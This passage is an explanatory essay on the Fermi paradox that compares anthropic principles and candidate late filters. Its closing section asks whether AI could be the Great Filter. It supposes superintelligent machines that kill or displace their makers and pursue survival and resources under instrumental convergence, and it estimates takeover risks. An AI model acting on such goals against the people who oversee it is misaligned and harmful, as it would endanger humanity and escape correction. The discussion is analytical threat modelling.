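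These numbers cover only expanding civilizations. Estimating the number of quiet ones requires the ratio of quiet to expanding civilizations, which is roughly 1/q. Hanson and colleagues calculate that this ratio must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active today, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Both thresholds are for expansion at nearly the speed of light, and at half that speed they are eight and four times lower, respectively. People who hope that humanity will expand should therefore not expect to find neighbours. When one of the researchers asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied a ratio of only about 2.5.

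The model does not determine the ratio, so Grace's argument still applies within it. Hanson and colleagues briefly mention that SIA weights each possible ratio by its size. If you started with even odds between ratios of 10 and 10,000, you should end up favouring the larger by 1,000 to 1. You would then believe that expanding civilizations hold almost half of the universe and that humanity has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining them.

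The case for a deadline depends on humanity having appeared surprisingly early. If the major steps in evolution were not hard, or if planets around long-lived stars cannot support complex life, the time at which we appeared is much less surprising.

It also matters whether we would notice these civilizations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread and leave only faint traces. The lack of a visible frontier would then be much weaker evidence that no one is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for such subtle changes. The empty sky would no longer rule out slow expansion, but the rest of their model still works as long as we would know if we were inside an occupied region. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders across the sky.

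If the machines also left planets like Earth alone, even our existence would not be evidence against them. Most civilizations at our stage could then become invisible expanders, and SIA would give us no reason to favor worlds where such civilizations died out.

### How many civilizations SIA expects us to see

The grabby aliens model uses our date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, estimated that rate with SIA instead. He started from a log-uniform prior and multiplied the probability of each rate by the rate itself, as SIA requires if q stays the same, because more expanding civilizations then imply more civilizations at our stage. He then multiplied the result by the share of space that would still be free of expanding civilizations today.

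The two factors confine the rate to a range of about three orders of magnitude. If it were much lower, few civilizations like ours would exist, and if it were much higher, they would have nowhere left to arise. From this Olson derived that the expected number of expanding civilizations visible to us is 1/v³ − 1, and the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³.

The last column of the table follows from the same model. It shows how much of the universe we should expect others to occupy already if a perfect survey of the sky found nobody.

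| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Expected number visible | Chance that at least one is visible | Share of space already occupied if a perfect survey finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 49% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 27% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 3% | 49% |

Before any survey, the expected share is 50 percent at every expansion speed, close to the estimate from the grabby aliens model. A perfect survey that found nothing would sharply lower this share if expansion is slow, because slow expanders should be easy to see.

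The distant future looks crowded under SIA even after such a survey. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, Olson's formula for the final state of the universe implies that they will eventually fill about 95 percent of it.

Earlier estimates based on SSA required a guess about how typical our date is and a model of how often life will arise in the far future. Olson needs neither, and his results hardly depend on the details of cosmology or the width of the prior. Lacki considered a prior for the frequency of life that spans 10¹²² powers of ten, and SIA would narrow even that to about three powers of ten. Olson lists this insensitivity as both an advantage and a possible reason for suspicion, because nearly all the information then comes from SIA. He considers SIA the weakest part of the argument.

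His estimate does not depend on the chance q, but SIA still favours low values of q, as in Grace's argument. We should therefore expect other civilizations to be expanding already, but lower our estimate of humanity's chance of doing the same.

### Slow ships and a possible test

Olson and Ord extended this model to the speed of expansion, v. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and they found that it also divides the prior probability of each speed by v³. The volume that settlers claim grows with the cube of their speed, so slower settlers leave more room for civilizations like ours to arise today.

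They imagine somebody who attends two equally convincing lectures, one on the insurmountable difficulties of fast space flight and the other on what an advanced civilization could achieve. The listener comes away thinking that the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light. Under SIA, the odds become 729 to 1 (9³ to 1) in favor of the lower speed, so the listener should be 99.9 percent sure of it.

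Olson and Ord think we could test this prediction fairly soon. At the time, Breakthrough Starshot was a project to send spacecraft to other stars at a fifth of the speed of light, and SIA implied that it would run into unforeseen and frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel turned out to be practical, that would count against their use of SIA and remove the support for their pessimism about humanity's survival.

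But the test is strong only if we know little about the sky. Slow settlers should be visible from far away, so a search that finds none shifts the odds back towards fast travel. The next table applies their formula to the listener at the lectures.

| Share of visible expansions that a survey would have detected | Chance of the lower speed after it finds none |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% |
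| 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 1 in 2 | 63% |
| All | 50% |

Olson and Ord leave open which row describes existing observations. If astronomers would already have noticed most expanding civilizations, SIA predicts almost nothing about spacecraft, and a fast probe would be little evidence against it. The shift towards a low q would be just as large, though, because a survey that finds no civilizations affects every value of q in the same way.

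### Arriving in a universe that others have filled

Lukas Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, asked how much room would be left for humanity. Assuming that civilizations travel between galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light, he counted about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets from which settlers could have reached the Milky Way by now. None has arrived, so the chance that such a planet produces an intergalactic civilization cannot be much above 1 in 10¹⁶. SIA raises the estimate towards this limit, and his median estimate is about 4 in 10¹⁷.

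He then simulated how civilizations spread through the universe at that rate and at others, weighting each rate by its probability. If settlers left Earth now, they would on average find 95 percent of the space they could reach already taken. Other civilizations would eventually reach about two thirds of what remained. That share stayed between about half and four fifths under the alternative assumptions he tried.

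Finnveden was less sure what would happen if civilizations had begun to appear very suddenly, perhaps because gamma-ray bursts had become rarer. He agreed with a commenter that SIA would strongly favour such a scenario, but thought its prior probability was small and very hard to quantify.

The simulation reveals little about the late filter, because he deliberately excluded most of it. He gave q a log-uniform prior between 1 in 10,000 and 1, while acknowledging that SIA would put a great deal of weight on much smaller values. He did this because nothing we do will affect the distant universe if no civilization can leave its own star system, and he wanted to concentrate on the worlds where our choices might affect it.

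The same commenter thought even this range, which averages about 10 percent, was too pessimistic. Finnveden agreed about the average but replied that the range was too optimistic in ruling out lower numbers, "which is what matters after the anthropic update".

### The same evidence under SIA and SSA

Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk put both principles through one larger model. It has eight parameters:

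- four for the difficulty of evolution: the number of hard steps, their average waiting time, the total length of the easier delays, and the chance of passing all the try-once steps
- two for habitability: the longest time that any planet stays habitable, and how hostile the early universe was
- two for expansion: its speed, and the chance that a civilization at our stage expands

Cook used three priors for the number of hard steps. The middle one gives a median of about one civilization at our stage in a volume the size of the observable universe. Cook's evidence was the age of the universe, the roughly 4.5 billion years Earth has been habitable and the billion or so it has left, and the absence of visible expanding civilizations. Cook also ran a version with only the weaker observation that we are not inside an occupied region.

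Under SIA, all three priors make it nearly certain that many expanding civilizations exist in the part of the universe that light from Earth could still reach. SIA also favours short-lived habitable planets, because planets around long-lived stars would not add civilizations in exactly our circumstances but could produce rivals that prevented us from arising.

Cook describes one world that fits the evidence especially well. It has five hard steps, each with an average wait of 75 billion years. Expanding civilizations travel at 80 percent of the speed of light. They already hold about 22 percent of the universe, and their light has reached about 35 percent. People on Earth would probably wait about 1.5 billion years to see them, and the chance that the light arrives within the next century is about one in twenty million. Only 2.5 percent of civilizations at our stage expand, which Cook calls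 the SIA doomsday argument "in action".

SSA gives a very different answer. If the reference class contains only civilizations that have not yet expanded, Cook finds about an 85 percent chance that there are no expanding civilizations in that part of the universe. Cook believes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this reference class, and says their paper may contain an error.

A simple example shows why SSA can favour either conclusion. Suppose 20 civilizations arise by about our date and 980 more would arise later, around long-lived stars. We would then be among the earliest 2 percent. SSA favours hypotheses on which the later 980 never arise, because they make us more typical. Expanding civilizations might set a deadline by taking the planets first, or the planets might be uninhabitable. In Cook's model, SSA usually favours the second explanation. But if you were certain that planets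 around long-lived stars can support advanced life, only the first would remain, and SSA would lead you to expect expanding civilizations.

Cook also tried a reference class that includes the members of expanding civilizations. SSA then favours the slowest possible expansion, because faster expansion creates more observers who are unlike us. Cook expected expanding civilizations to also simulate people at our stage, and so did not find this result very informative. Enough such simulations would also cancel SIA's support for a low q.

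### When SIA still implies a late filter

Hanson and colleagues leave the value of q open. The models that apply SIA all shift q downwards by the same rule, and their results for the late filter seem to differ mainly because their priors allow different values of q. The next table applies the rule to log-uniform priors with different lower limits.

| Lowest value of q allowed | Average q before SIA | Average q after SIA |
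|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4% | 2 in a billion |

The second row uses Finnveden's prior. His simulation applies about equally well to all three rows, because when q is lower, civilizations at our stage are correspondingly more common under SIA, and about as many of them expand. The rows differ only in humanity's own chance of expanding.

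Cook's prior was more hopeful and excluded any q below 1 percent. Its average was about 52 percent, and applying SIA, which divides the prior by q, lowers that to about 24 percent. This is a mild form of doomsday, but it depends on the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the same prior would have given values below 1 percent a probability of only about 0.7 percent, yet the median after SIA would have been less than 0.1 percent instead of about 13 percent.

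If q can be zero, for example because travel between galaxies is impossible, SIA may no longer imply that expansion has begun anywhere. With Finnveden's count of planets and a log-uniform prior on p that extends up to 1, SIA favours a world where q is zero over one where q is 10 percent by a factor of about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. A one-in-a-million prior probability that such travel is impossible would become odds of more than a billion to one that nobody travels between galaxies. Nearly every Earth-like planet could then have a civilization at our stage, as in Grace's original argument.

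Evidence about biology would limit this effect. If we knew that no more than one Earth-like planet in a trillion reaches our stage, the factor would be about 1,700, which would raise a one-in-a-million doubt to only about 1 in 600.

If expansion is possible at all, there are reasons to think that q cannot be extremely low. Olson, like Hanson, points out that a single decision to launch one self-replicating spacecraft is enough to begin an expansion, so it is hard to believe that choice alone would stop all but one civilization in ten billion. This argument does not apply to a physical obstacle, which would stop every civilization in the same way without any agreement among them.

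## Late filters without a catastrophe

Grace's argument predicts that q is small, but not that civilizations at our stage die. A civilization that lives for a billion years around its own star, or that spreads without leaving a visible trace, lowers q just as much as one that destroys itself next century.

Carl Shulman gave an example with four possibilities. In it, someone starts with the credences in the first column and then looks at the sky.

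| Intelligence is | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | about 50% |
| common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | about 50% |
| rare | 70% | 87.5% | close to 0% |

The empty sky rules out the first possibility, and the probabilities of the other three rise in proportion. SIA then almost eliminates the last one, because a universe where intelligence is rare has few civilizations at our stage. Shulman suggested two ways civilizations could be common but invisible. Self-replicating probes might protect the natural environment and stop anyone from changing it visibly, or the thin matter between the stars might destroy even slow ships.

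The two surviving possibilities end at even odds only because they began at even odds. SIA favours possibilities with more people at our stage, whatever happens to those people afterwards (unless quiet civilizations simulate people like us, which would favour survival). Someone who began with 1 percent for invisible civilizations and 9 percent for self-destroying ones would end at about 10 and 90 percent, so whether the argument points to doomsday depends on the prior.

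### What a late filter has to stop

Shulman's even split also assumes that the two late filters are equally reliable. With N at 10²⁰ stars, a filter that stops 99 civilizations in 100 fits an empty sky only if at most about 100 civilizations are at our stage. A filter that stops all but one in ten billion allows about ten billion of them, and one that stops every civilization allows one at every star. SIA weights the three filters in proportion to the number of civilizations each allows. If the filters were equally likely beforehand, the perfect one would afterward be 10¹⁸ times as probable as the 99 percent one.

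Alexander (2014) makes the same demand informally in *Don't fear the Filter*, arguing that the Great Filter must have almost no exceptions and that nuclear war and global warming are therefore unlikely candidates. This requirement applies to whatever is supposed to account for most of the filter. A danger that destroys 99 percent of civilizations could still contribute a factor of 100.

A late filter also has to stop every faction within each civilization. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, object that explanations based on alien preferences assume a "uniformity of motive". They list several groups that might want to expand:

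- enthusiasts, such as religious groups, space societies and people who want to spread value across the universe
- criminals or oppressed minorities who want to escape
- rulers who want to reach distant places before anyone can escape to them
- people who want to protect their civilization from a local disaster
- people who fear that another civilization will take everything first

Suppose a typical civilization has 1,000 such factions over its history, each able to launch a probe. To keep q below 1 in 10 billion, the average chance that a faction launches one must be below 1 in 10 trillion. This is harder if the civilization survives, because it must keep avoiding a launch for as long as it lasts. If it lasts 500 million years, the chance of a launch in any given century must be below about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶.

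These figures treat the factions and the centuries as independent. A common cause, such as a law of physics or a police force that never loses control, could stop every faction in every century. Without one, it is hard to see how a peaceful late filter could be large enough.

### Limits on travel

A physical barrier would be the most reliable filter, but Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that no such barrier is likely, even between galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and to automate any task they can perform.

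Their plan starts with machines that mine Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. The first mirrors supply power for more mining, so the work speeds up, and the planet is gone after about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at every galaxy within reach, so the probes need rockets only to slow down when they arrive. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. For comparison, an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns.

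| Rocket | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Time for the Sun to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, the launches would need the Sun's output for about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that civilizations in more than two and a half million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

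They considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. A probe at 99 percent of light speed would explode if it hit a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram, and the number of probes needed to get one through grows exponentially with the amount of dust. They estimated that about 31 probes would be enough for the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives several hundred trillion. They concluded that this much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster that includes our galaxy. By their own figures, the extra dust would matter less for slower probes, raising the number needed per galaxy from two to at most about 1,000.

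This work is a good reason to doubt that interstellar travel is impossible, but SIA favors a perfect barrier so strongly that it may outweigh that doubt. Suppose the design convinces you that the chance that nobody can ever travel between stars is only one in a trillion. If you otherwise expect a filter that stops 99 percent of civilizations, SIA could still make the perfect barrier about a million times as probable as that filter. A much lower prior would be hard to justify, because nobody has built a self-copying probe. A critic could fairly treat this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher, since a rule for counting observers outweighs engineering evidence.

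A civilization confined to its own star could still surround that star with collectors, so a travel barrier would also fail to explain why the search of about five million stars described earlier has produced no confirmed case. If 1 civilization in 100 built a swarm of collectors that the search would have detected, p could not be much higher than 1 in 50,000. That limit lowers the highest p the barrier allows by several powers of ten, but it still allows far more civilizations at our stage than a war that destroys 99 percent of them.

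### Governments that keep everyone at home

If interstellar travel is possible, lack of interest is unlikely to keep every civilization from settling space. Oesterheld points out in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* that a filter of this kind would give the most influence to the few civilizations that do want to settle space. The more civilizations there are, the harder it is to explain why those few have not already arrived.

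Enforcement could prevent expansion even if some people still wanted to expand. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson explained why most disasters would make poor filters. He estimated that Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years, and he doubted that any hard step had occurred in the last half billion. Even if a disaster killed most animals and plants, complex cells and sexual reproduction would probably survive. Intelligence could then evolve again, so the disaster would only cause a delay.

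Self-destruction is a weaker candidate for a late filter if another civilization can arise afterward. If recovery took 100 million years, a planet like ours would have time for about 15 more civilizations. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of destroying itself, there would be a 14 percent chance that at least one survived.

Hanson described wars and similar disasters as failures of too little coordination, which a world government might prevent. He also considered the opposite failure, too much coordination, in which a world government bans expansion because it fears that colonists would escape its control and eventually become more powerful than the government. He thought both failures unlikely, but worried about them roughly equally.

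He was more definite in a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*. In 2010 he had guessed that almost all of the filter was behind us, but he now thought a substantial amount lay ahead, mostly in the risk of a stable and restrictive world government. He argued that the world's cultures are merging and that governments are gaining capacity and scope, and expected these trends to continue even if our civilization fell and another replaced it. He saw four possible endings:

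1. Colonists leave freely and settle other stars.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no civilization ever arises on Earth again.
3. Colonists leave, but Earth's government controls them permanently.
4. An entrenched government stops anyone from leaving.

The last three belong to the late filter, and Hanson thought the fourth contributed the most. Once there was nothing left to invent, such a government would only have to keep its existing powers, without needing to adapt.

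A reader objected that none of these outcomes seems permanent enough to last half a billion years. For a government to have even odds of lasting that long, its chance of losing control in any century would have to be about 1 in 7 million. Hanson could reply that one restrictive government might replace another before anybody left. But his evidence comes from the recent history of a single species. It may be a good reason to worry about humanity's future without being a reason to expect the same result almost everywhere. Even if nine civilizations in ten ended this way, that would account for only one power of ten in the filter.

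A government that feared colonists might also decide to expand first. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the best way to stop colonists from escaping is to send "police probes" to their possible destinations. The probes could remain unobtrusive, so nobody else would see the expansion.

### Zoos, departures and dull technology

According to the zoo hypothesis, an older civilization leaves young ones like ours alone and hides its presence from them. The first civilization to send out probes could program them to stop later civilizations from building their own. Its decision would then bind everyone in the region, so the hypothesis does not require every species to think alike. The older civilization would also have to leave almost every star looking natural. If it let younger civilizations evolve undisturbed, there could be as many at our stage as under any other late filter, so SIA would not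 count against the hypothesis.

The transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilizations invariably leave our universe or turn into something we could not recognize. Since nobody enforces this, the hypothesis requires every faction of every species to make the same choice. Armstrong and Sandberg thought such explanations might be hard to believe when applied to millions of other galaxies as well.

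Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, looks for a less extreme explanation in a principle of "radical mundanity". He supposes that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above our own, without new physics or enormous engineering projects, and that our galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations at that level. He suggests about 100,000, which is roughly midway in powers of ten between a single civilization and ten billion.

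These civilizations could still send out self-copying probes, but Corbet expects them to stop out of boredom and fear. Each new encounter would teach them less, while the risk of their probes turning dangerous would remain. In his rough model, the probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light. Within about two million years, they travel about 1,800 light years, explore about a thousandth of the galaxy and meet 100 other civilizations. Corbet chose 100 encounters as a plausible point for a civilization to lose interest.

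The limit on exploration does not explain why we have found no probes here. If each of the 100,000 civilizations explored a thousandth of the galaxy, an average star would lie inside about 100 explored regions. Corbet has to add that Earth is too ordinary to attract visitors, or that civilizations detect one another by radio and never bother to explore. He acknowledges that the weakest part of his argument may be that it requires every civilization in the galaxy to send out no self-copying probes, or to stop early. Boredom might discourage scientists, but not people who wanted to escape or find somewhere safer to live.

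SIA also fits badly with a modest number of civilizations. If a technological plateau stopped every civilization, a galaxy with one at every star would be as quiet on the largest scales as the galaxy Corbet describes. It would also contain about a million times as many civilizations at our stage, so SIA would favor it. Corbet does not use SIA and bases his number on the idea that humanity is not special.

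### Sleeping until the universe cools

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that old civilizations have already spread widely but are now mostly inactive. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, because the civilizations are waiting for the universe to get colder.

The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

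kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This minimum is known as Landauer's limit. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but it must still erase bits to correct errors and to create blank memory.

Today the radiation that fills space has a temperature of about 3 kelvin, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits. The expansion of the universe is cooling this radiation, and after about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will settle near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. One joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this estimate, a civilization that waited could do more computing with the energy in Earth's mass than it could do today with the energy in all the mass of the observable universe.

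The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. The authors consider a system running at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, which would make the ratio of temperatures about 300 million. That would still be a large gain for waiting about 270 billion years.

The hypothesis needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
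4. They can defend their territory against others.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is almost invisible.

The fifth assumption looks too weak, since a single civilization that stayed awake could become visible. The paper replies that sleepers would leave machines behind to guard their resources. These machines could stop younger civilizations from launching self-copying probes, so every civilization in the region would seem to have chosen restraint.

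The guards should also prevent natural processes from wasting resources. Starlight carries away less than 0.1 percent of a star's mass over its lifetime, so the authors thought sleepers could let stars shine without losing much. Collisions between galaxies waste more, because they can throw matter out into empty space. Moving a galaxy out of the way would release as much light as 500 trillion suns, and astronomers have seen nothing of the kind. The authors concluded that any sleepers near us must care little about saving such matter, or about gathering more from distant galaxies. In the post *Hidden universal expansion*, one of them admits that it is hard to explain why sleepers would hide and why they wouldn't at least have machines collecting gas between the galaxies.

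Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the reason for waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that the basic resource for erasing bits is negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible disorder and its actual disorder. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature. Under Landauer's limit, cold surroundings help only if the computer has to transfer its disorder to them.

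For example, suppose a civilization has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the colder object. This works until both objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far apart the temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature of space, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting. The present universe is full of matter usable in this way.

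Waiting does pay once a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then between the matter and the surrounding radiation. If the matter is at temperature M and the radiation at T, the number of possible erasures is proportional to

M/T − 1 − ln(M/T).

With the matter at 300 kelvin and the radiation at 3 kelvin, this comes to about 94. If the civilization waits until the radiation is at 0.003 kelvin, the figure rises to about 100,000, roughly a thousand times as much. If it uses up the initial temperature difference at once, it gains almost nothing from the later cooling. The aestivation argument is therefore correct for a universe that, unlike ours, has already run down.

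Even in that universe, a civilization could enclose some of the radiation in a container and use it as another cold object. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space gives civilizations an extra reason to take control of more matter now rather than stay inactive.

Sandberg confirmed to his critics that they had summarized his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. In their paper, they accepted that a civilization could use an ordered system instead of energy to erase information, but they assumed that making such a system would take work unless one could be found untapped in nature. In Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, one of them says that waiting is best "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". The critics argue that ordinary matter can serve as the sink.

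The rebuttal removes the main motive for aestivation, but the same author suggests that civilizations might also sleep to meet others that evolve later. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the surrounding radiation as infinite, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions.

SIA supports the aestivation hypothesis less than its proponents suggest. They argue that SIA favours the hypothesis because the sleeping civilizations could eventually create enormous numbers of observers. But people who wake up in a trillion years will know they are not at our stage, so they do not count unless they are simulated people who seem to live in our time.

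### Which of these outcomes would be bad

If the obstacle is physical, humanity could live around the Sun for as long as the Sun can support life. People who mainly value the number of future lives would still consider this an enormous loss compared with settling billions of galaxies. But nobody would have to die early or live under oppression, and no precaution could have prevented the loss. Voluntary restraint would be better still for those who chose it. Corbet thinks a mundane galaxy would be less frightening than a crowded or an empty one, though perhaps slightly disappointing.

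A permanent world government of the kind Hanson describes would be bad even if everyone survived, because it would repress dissent and leave no way to correct its mistakes. A zoo could be comfortable or cruel, depending on its keepers. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note that keepers would eventually have to limit a young civilization's technology or admit it to their own society. Aestivation would delay a civilization that chose it, but its guards might permanently limit everyone else.

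Suppose Shulman's 5 percent for invisible civilizations consists of 3 percent for physical limits or voluntary restraint, 1 percent for oppressive governments and 1 percent for hidden older civilizations. If all the filters are equally reliable, SIA raises these to about 30, 10 and 10 percent, and leaves 50 percent for self-destruction. The chance of extinction or permanent oppression by our own government is then about 60 percent, even though humanity is almost certain not to expand visibly. Self-destruction keeps its 50 percent only if it is as reliable as a law of physics. If even one civilization in a million avoided it, SIA would shift nearly all of that probability to the other filters.

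## Artificial intelligence as the filter

Many people who worry that humanity will destroy itself now worry most about artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that a machine far more capable than people will pursue its own goals and kill or displace its makers because they are in its way. Even if this happened to nearly every civilization at our stage, it might not explain why we see no other civilizations, because the machine would survive and could settle the stars that its makers never reached.

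### Why an AI that expands is not a filter

Grace noted in 2010, in *light cone eating ai explosions are not filters*, that a disaster can destroy humanity without closing the path to space colonization. (A light cone is the region that light from an event can reach, which is also the largest region the event could ever affect.) A superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds human abilities, would presumably be better at colonizing the stars than humans are. If it did colonize them, our star would have passed the entire Great Filter.

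She excluded repressive states and the gradual loss of everything we value for the same reason, since a civilization might still settle the galaxy after either. She also ruled out disasters that are "too big", such as a collapse of space that destroys the observable universe, because we would not be here if an earlier civilization had set one off.

Hanson argued in a single bracketed sentence that the disaster ahead cannot be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". He applied the same test to "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of everything they touch. Fast-spreading goo would also be visible, so only slow-spreading goo could be part of a late filter.

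That sentence prompted Gregory Lewis to write *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), which he had first posted in 2012. He argued that if AI had ended many earlier civilizations, we should see their machines spreading across the universe, or those machines would already have wiped us out. He concluded that the more confident you are of a late filter, the less confident you should be of a high risk from expanding AI, and vice versa.

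A commenter under the 2012 version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, replied that researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, had never thought unfriendly AI could be the filter. In their view, it "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. It makes the puzzle worse because a civilization that would never have left its home planet might still build machines that do.

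### How small the risk would have to be

The chance q covers every visible expansion, whoever leads it. Let a be the chance that a civilization at our stage loses control to machines that then expand visibly, and b the chance that it expands in any other way. Then

q = a + b,

so a cannot be larger than q. For example, if N is 10²⁰ and p is 1 in a billion, we should expect about 10¹¹ civilizations at our stage. The empty sky then implies that q is not much more than 1 in 10¹¹, and neither is the chance of a takeover by expanding machines.

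Of course, you may not be sure that the filter is late. Let c be your credence in a late filter of this size, and r the risk of such a takeover if there is no late filter. Your overall estimate is

c·a + (1 − c)·r,

and the first term is negligible.

| Credence in a very large late filter (c) | Risk of takeover by expanding machines if r is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

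In the third row, you are also at least 90 percent sure that humanity will never expand visibly, for some reason other than expanding machines. A smaller late filter gives less reassurance about AI. If 1 civilization in 100 expands, *a* could be as high as 1 percent, and the total in the third row could be almost 3 percent.

SIA matters here because it raises c. In a companion post, *sia says ai is no big threat*, Grace explained that if an AI explosion lies ahead of us, ours is the first civilization in roughly our whole past light cone to reach this stage. If no explosion lies ahead, many civilizations could have reached it. SIA therefore counts against an explosion by a factor equal to the extra early filter that an explosion requires.

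However, SIA provides no information about who would lead an expansion. In the earlier example where every value of q was equally likely beforehand, SIA and the empty sky lowered humanity's chance of expanding from 50 percent to about 2 percent. If hostile machines would lead 40 percent of all expansions, whatever the value of q, the estimated chance of a takeover falls from 20 percent to about 0.9 percent, and that of a better expansion falls from 30 percent to about 1.3 percent. The odds between them remain 2 to 3. As Grace put it, we are less likely than we thought to colonize space, whether peacefully or horribly.

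Under SSA, the result depends on whether your reference class includes machines. Three possible futures, with numbers taken from Olum, show how. In the first, humanity dies out after 200 billion births. In the second, machines replace humanity at the same point and go on to number 200 trillion. In the third, there are 200 trillion humans. If the class includes machines, SSA favours early extinction over each of the other two futures by about 1,000 to 1. If it excludes them, SSA favours both early extinction and replacement over the long human future by 1,000 to 1.

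### Machines too fast to see

Another commenter under Lewis's post suggested that AI might expand at almost the speed of light. At 99.9 percent of that speed, machines would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind the first light from their expansion. A young civilization would almost never see them coming, so an empty sky would be no evidence against them.

As with other fast settlers, this holds only if you treat your own existence as given. Someone in the same discussion pointed out in reply that colonization would also have prevented our observations, which makes the speed irrelevant under SIA. The same reasoning applies to Grace's disasters that are too big to see coming.

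Someone who rejects SIA can keep the suggestion, but it does not make AI a late filter. If machines expand this fast, we would expect to see an empty sky even if every civilization at our stage went on to expand. Fast expansion would therefore be a reason to doubt that the Great Filter is large, but it would not change the danger from AI.

### Machines that stop, fail or stay at home

The objection applies only to AI that expands visibly. An AI that killed its makers and then did nothing would lower q as much as a nuclear war that killed them.

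Suppose AI destroys a share x of civilizations at our stage, a share s of the machines responsible go on to expand, and a share t of the surviving civilizations expand. Then

q = x·s + (1 − x)·t.

The next table assumes that all survivors expand, so that AI is the only late filter.

| Civilizations that AI destroys | Machines that then expand | q | Size of the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | all | 100% | none |
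| 99% | 1 in 10 | 11% | about one power of ten |
| 99% | none | 1% | two powers of ten |
| all but 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | three powers of ten |
| all but 1 in 10¹¹ | none | 1 in 10¹¹ | eleven powers of ten |

For AI alone to account for a filter of eleven powers of ten, it would have to destroy almost every civilization and then almost never expand into space itself. If something else stopped the surviving civilizations from expanding, AI would not need to destroy nearly all of them, but it would still have to almost never expand. For example, if q is 1 in 10¹¹ and AI destroys half of all civilizations, at most about one in 50 billion of the AIs that do so could go on to expand.

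Commenters have proposed several kinds of AI that might not expand into space. One might care only about stimulating its own reward signal. Another might kill everything on its planet to end suffering, and the makers of a third might restrict it to a fixed supply of resources. Any of these could exist, but it is hard to see why almost all AIs would be like them. An AI that wanted to end suffering would have the same reason to visit other inhabited planets. One that cared only about its reward signal would still have a reason to stop anyone else from gaining enough power to threaten it.

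Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes the difficulty more general. It holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as survival, self-improvement and resource acquisition. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, uses this thesis to explain why AI would come into conflict with its makers. But if the thesis is true, it also explains why the AI would spread beyond its home planet.

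Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a less violent ending. He models falling populations and forecasts that humanity will come close to extinction some time after the year 2500. He expects machines to replace the missing workers. He asks why we don't see machines colonizing the galaxy, and suggests that they never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working once their makers are gone.

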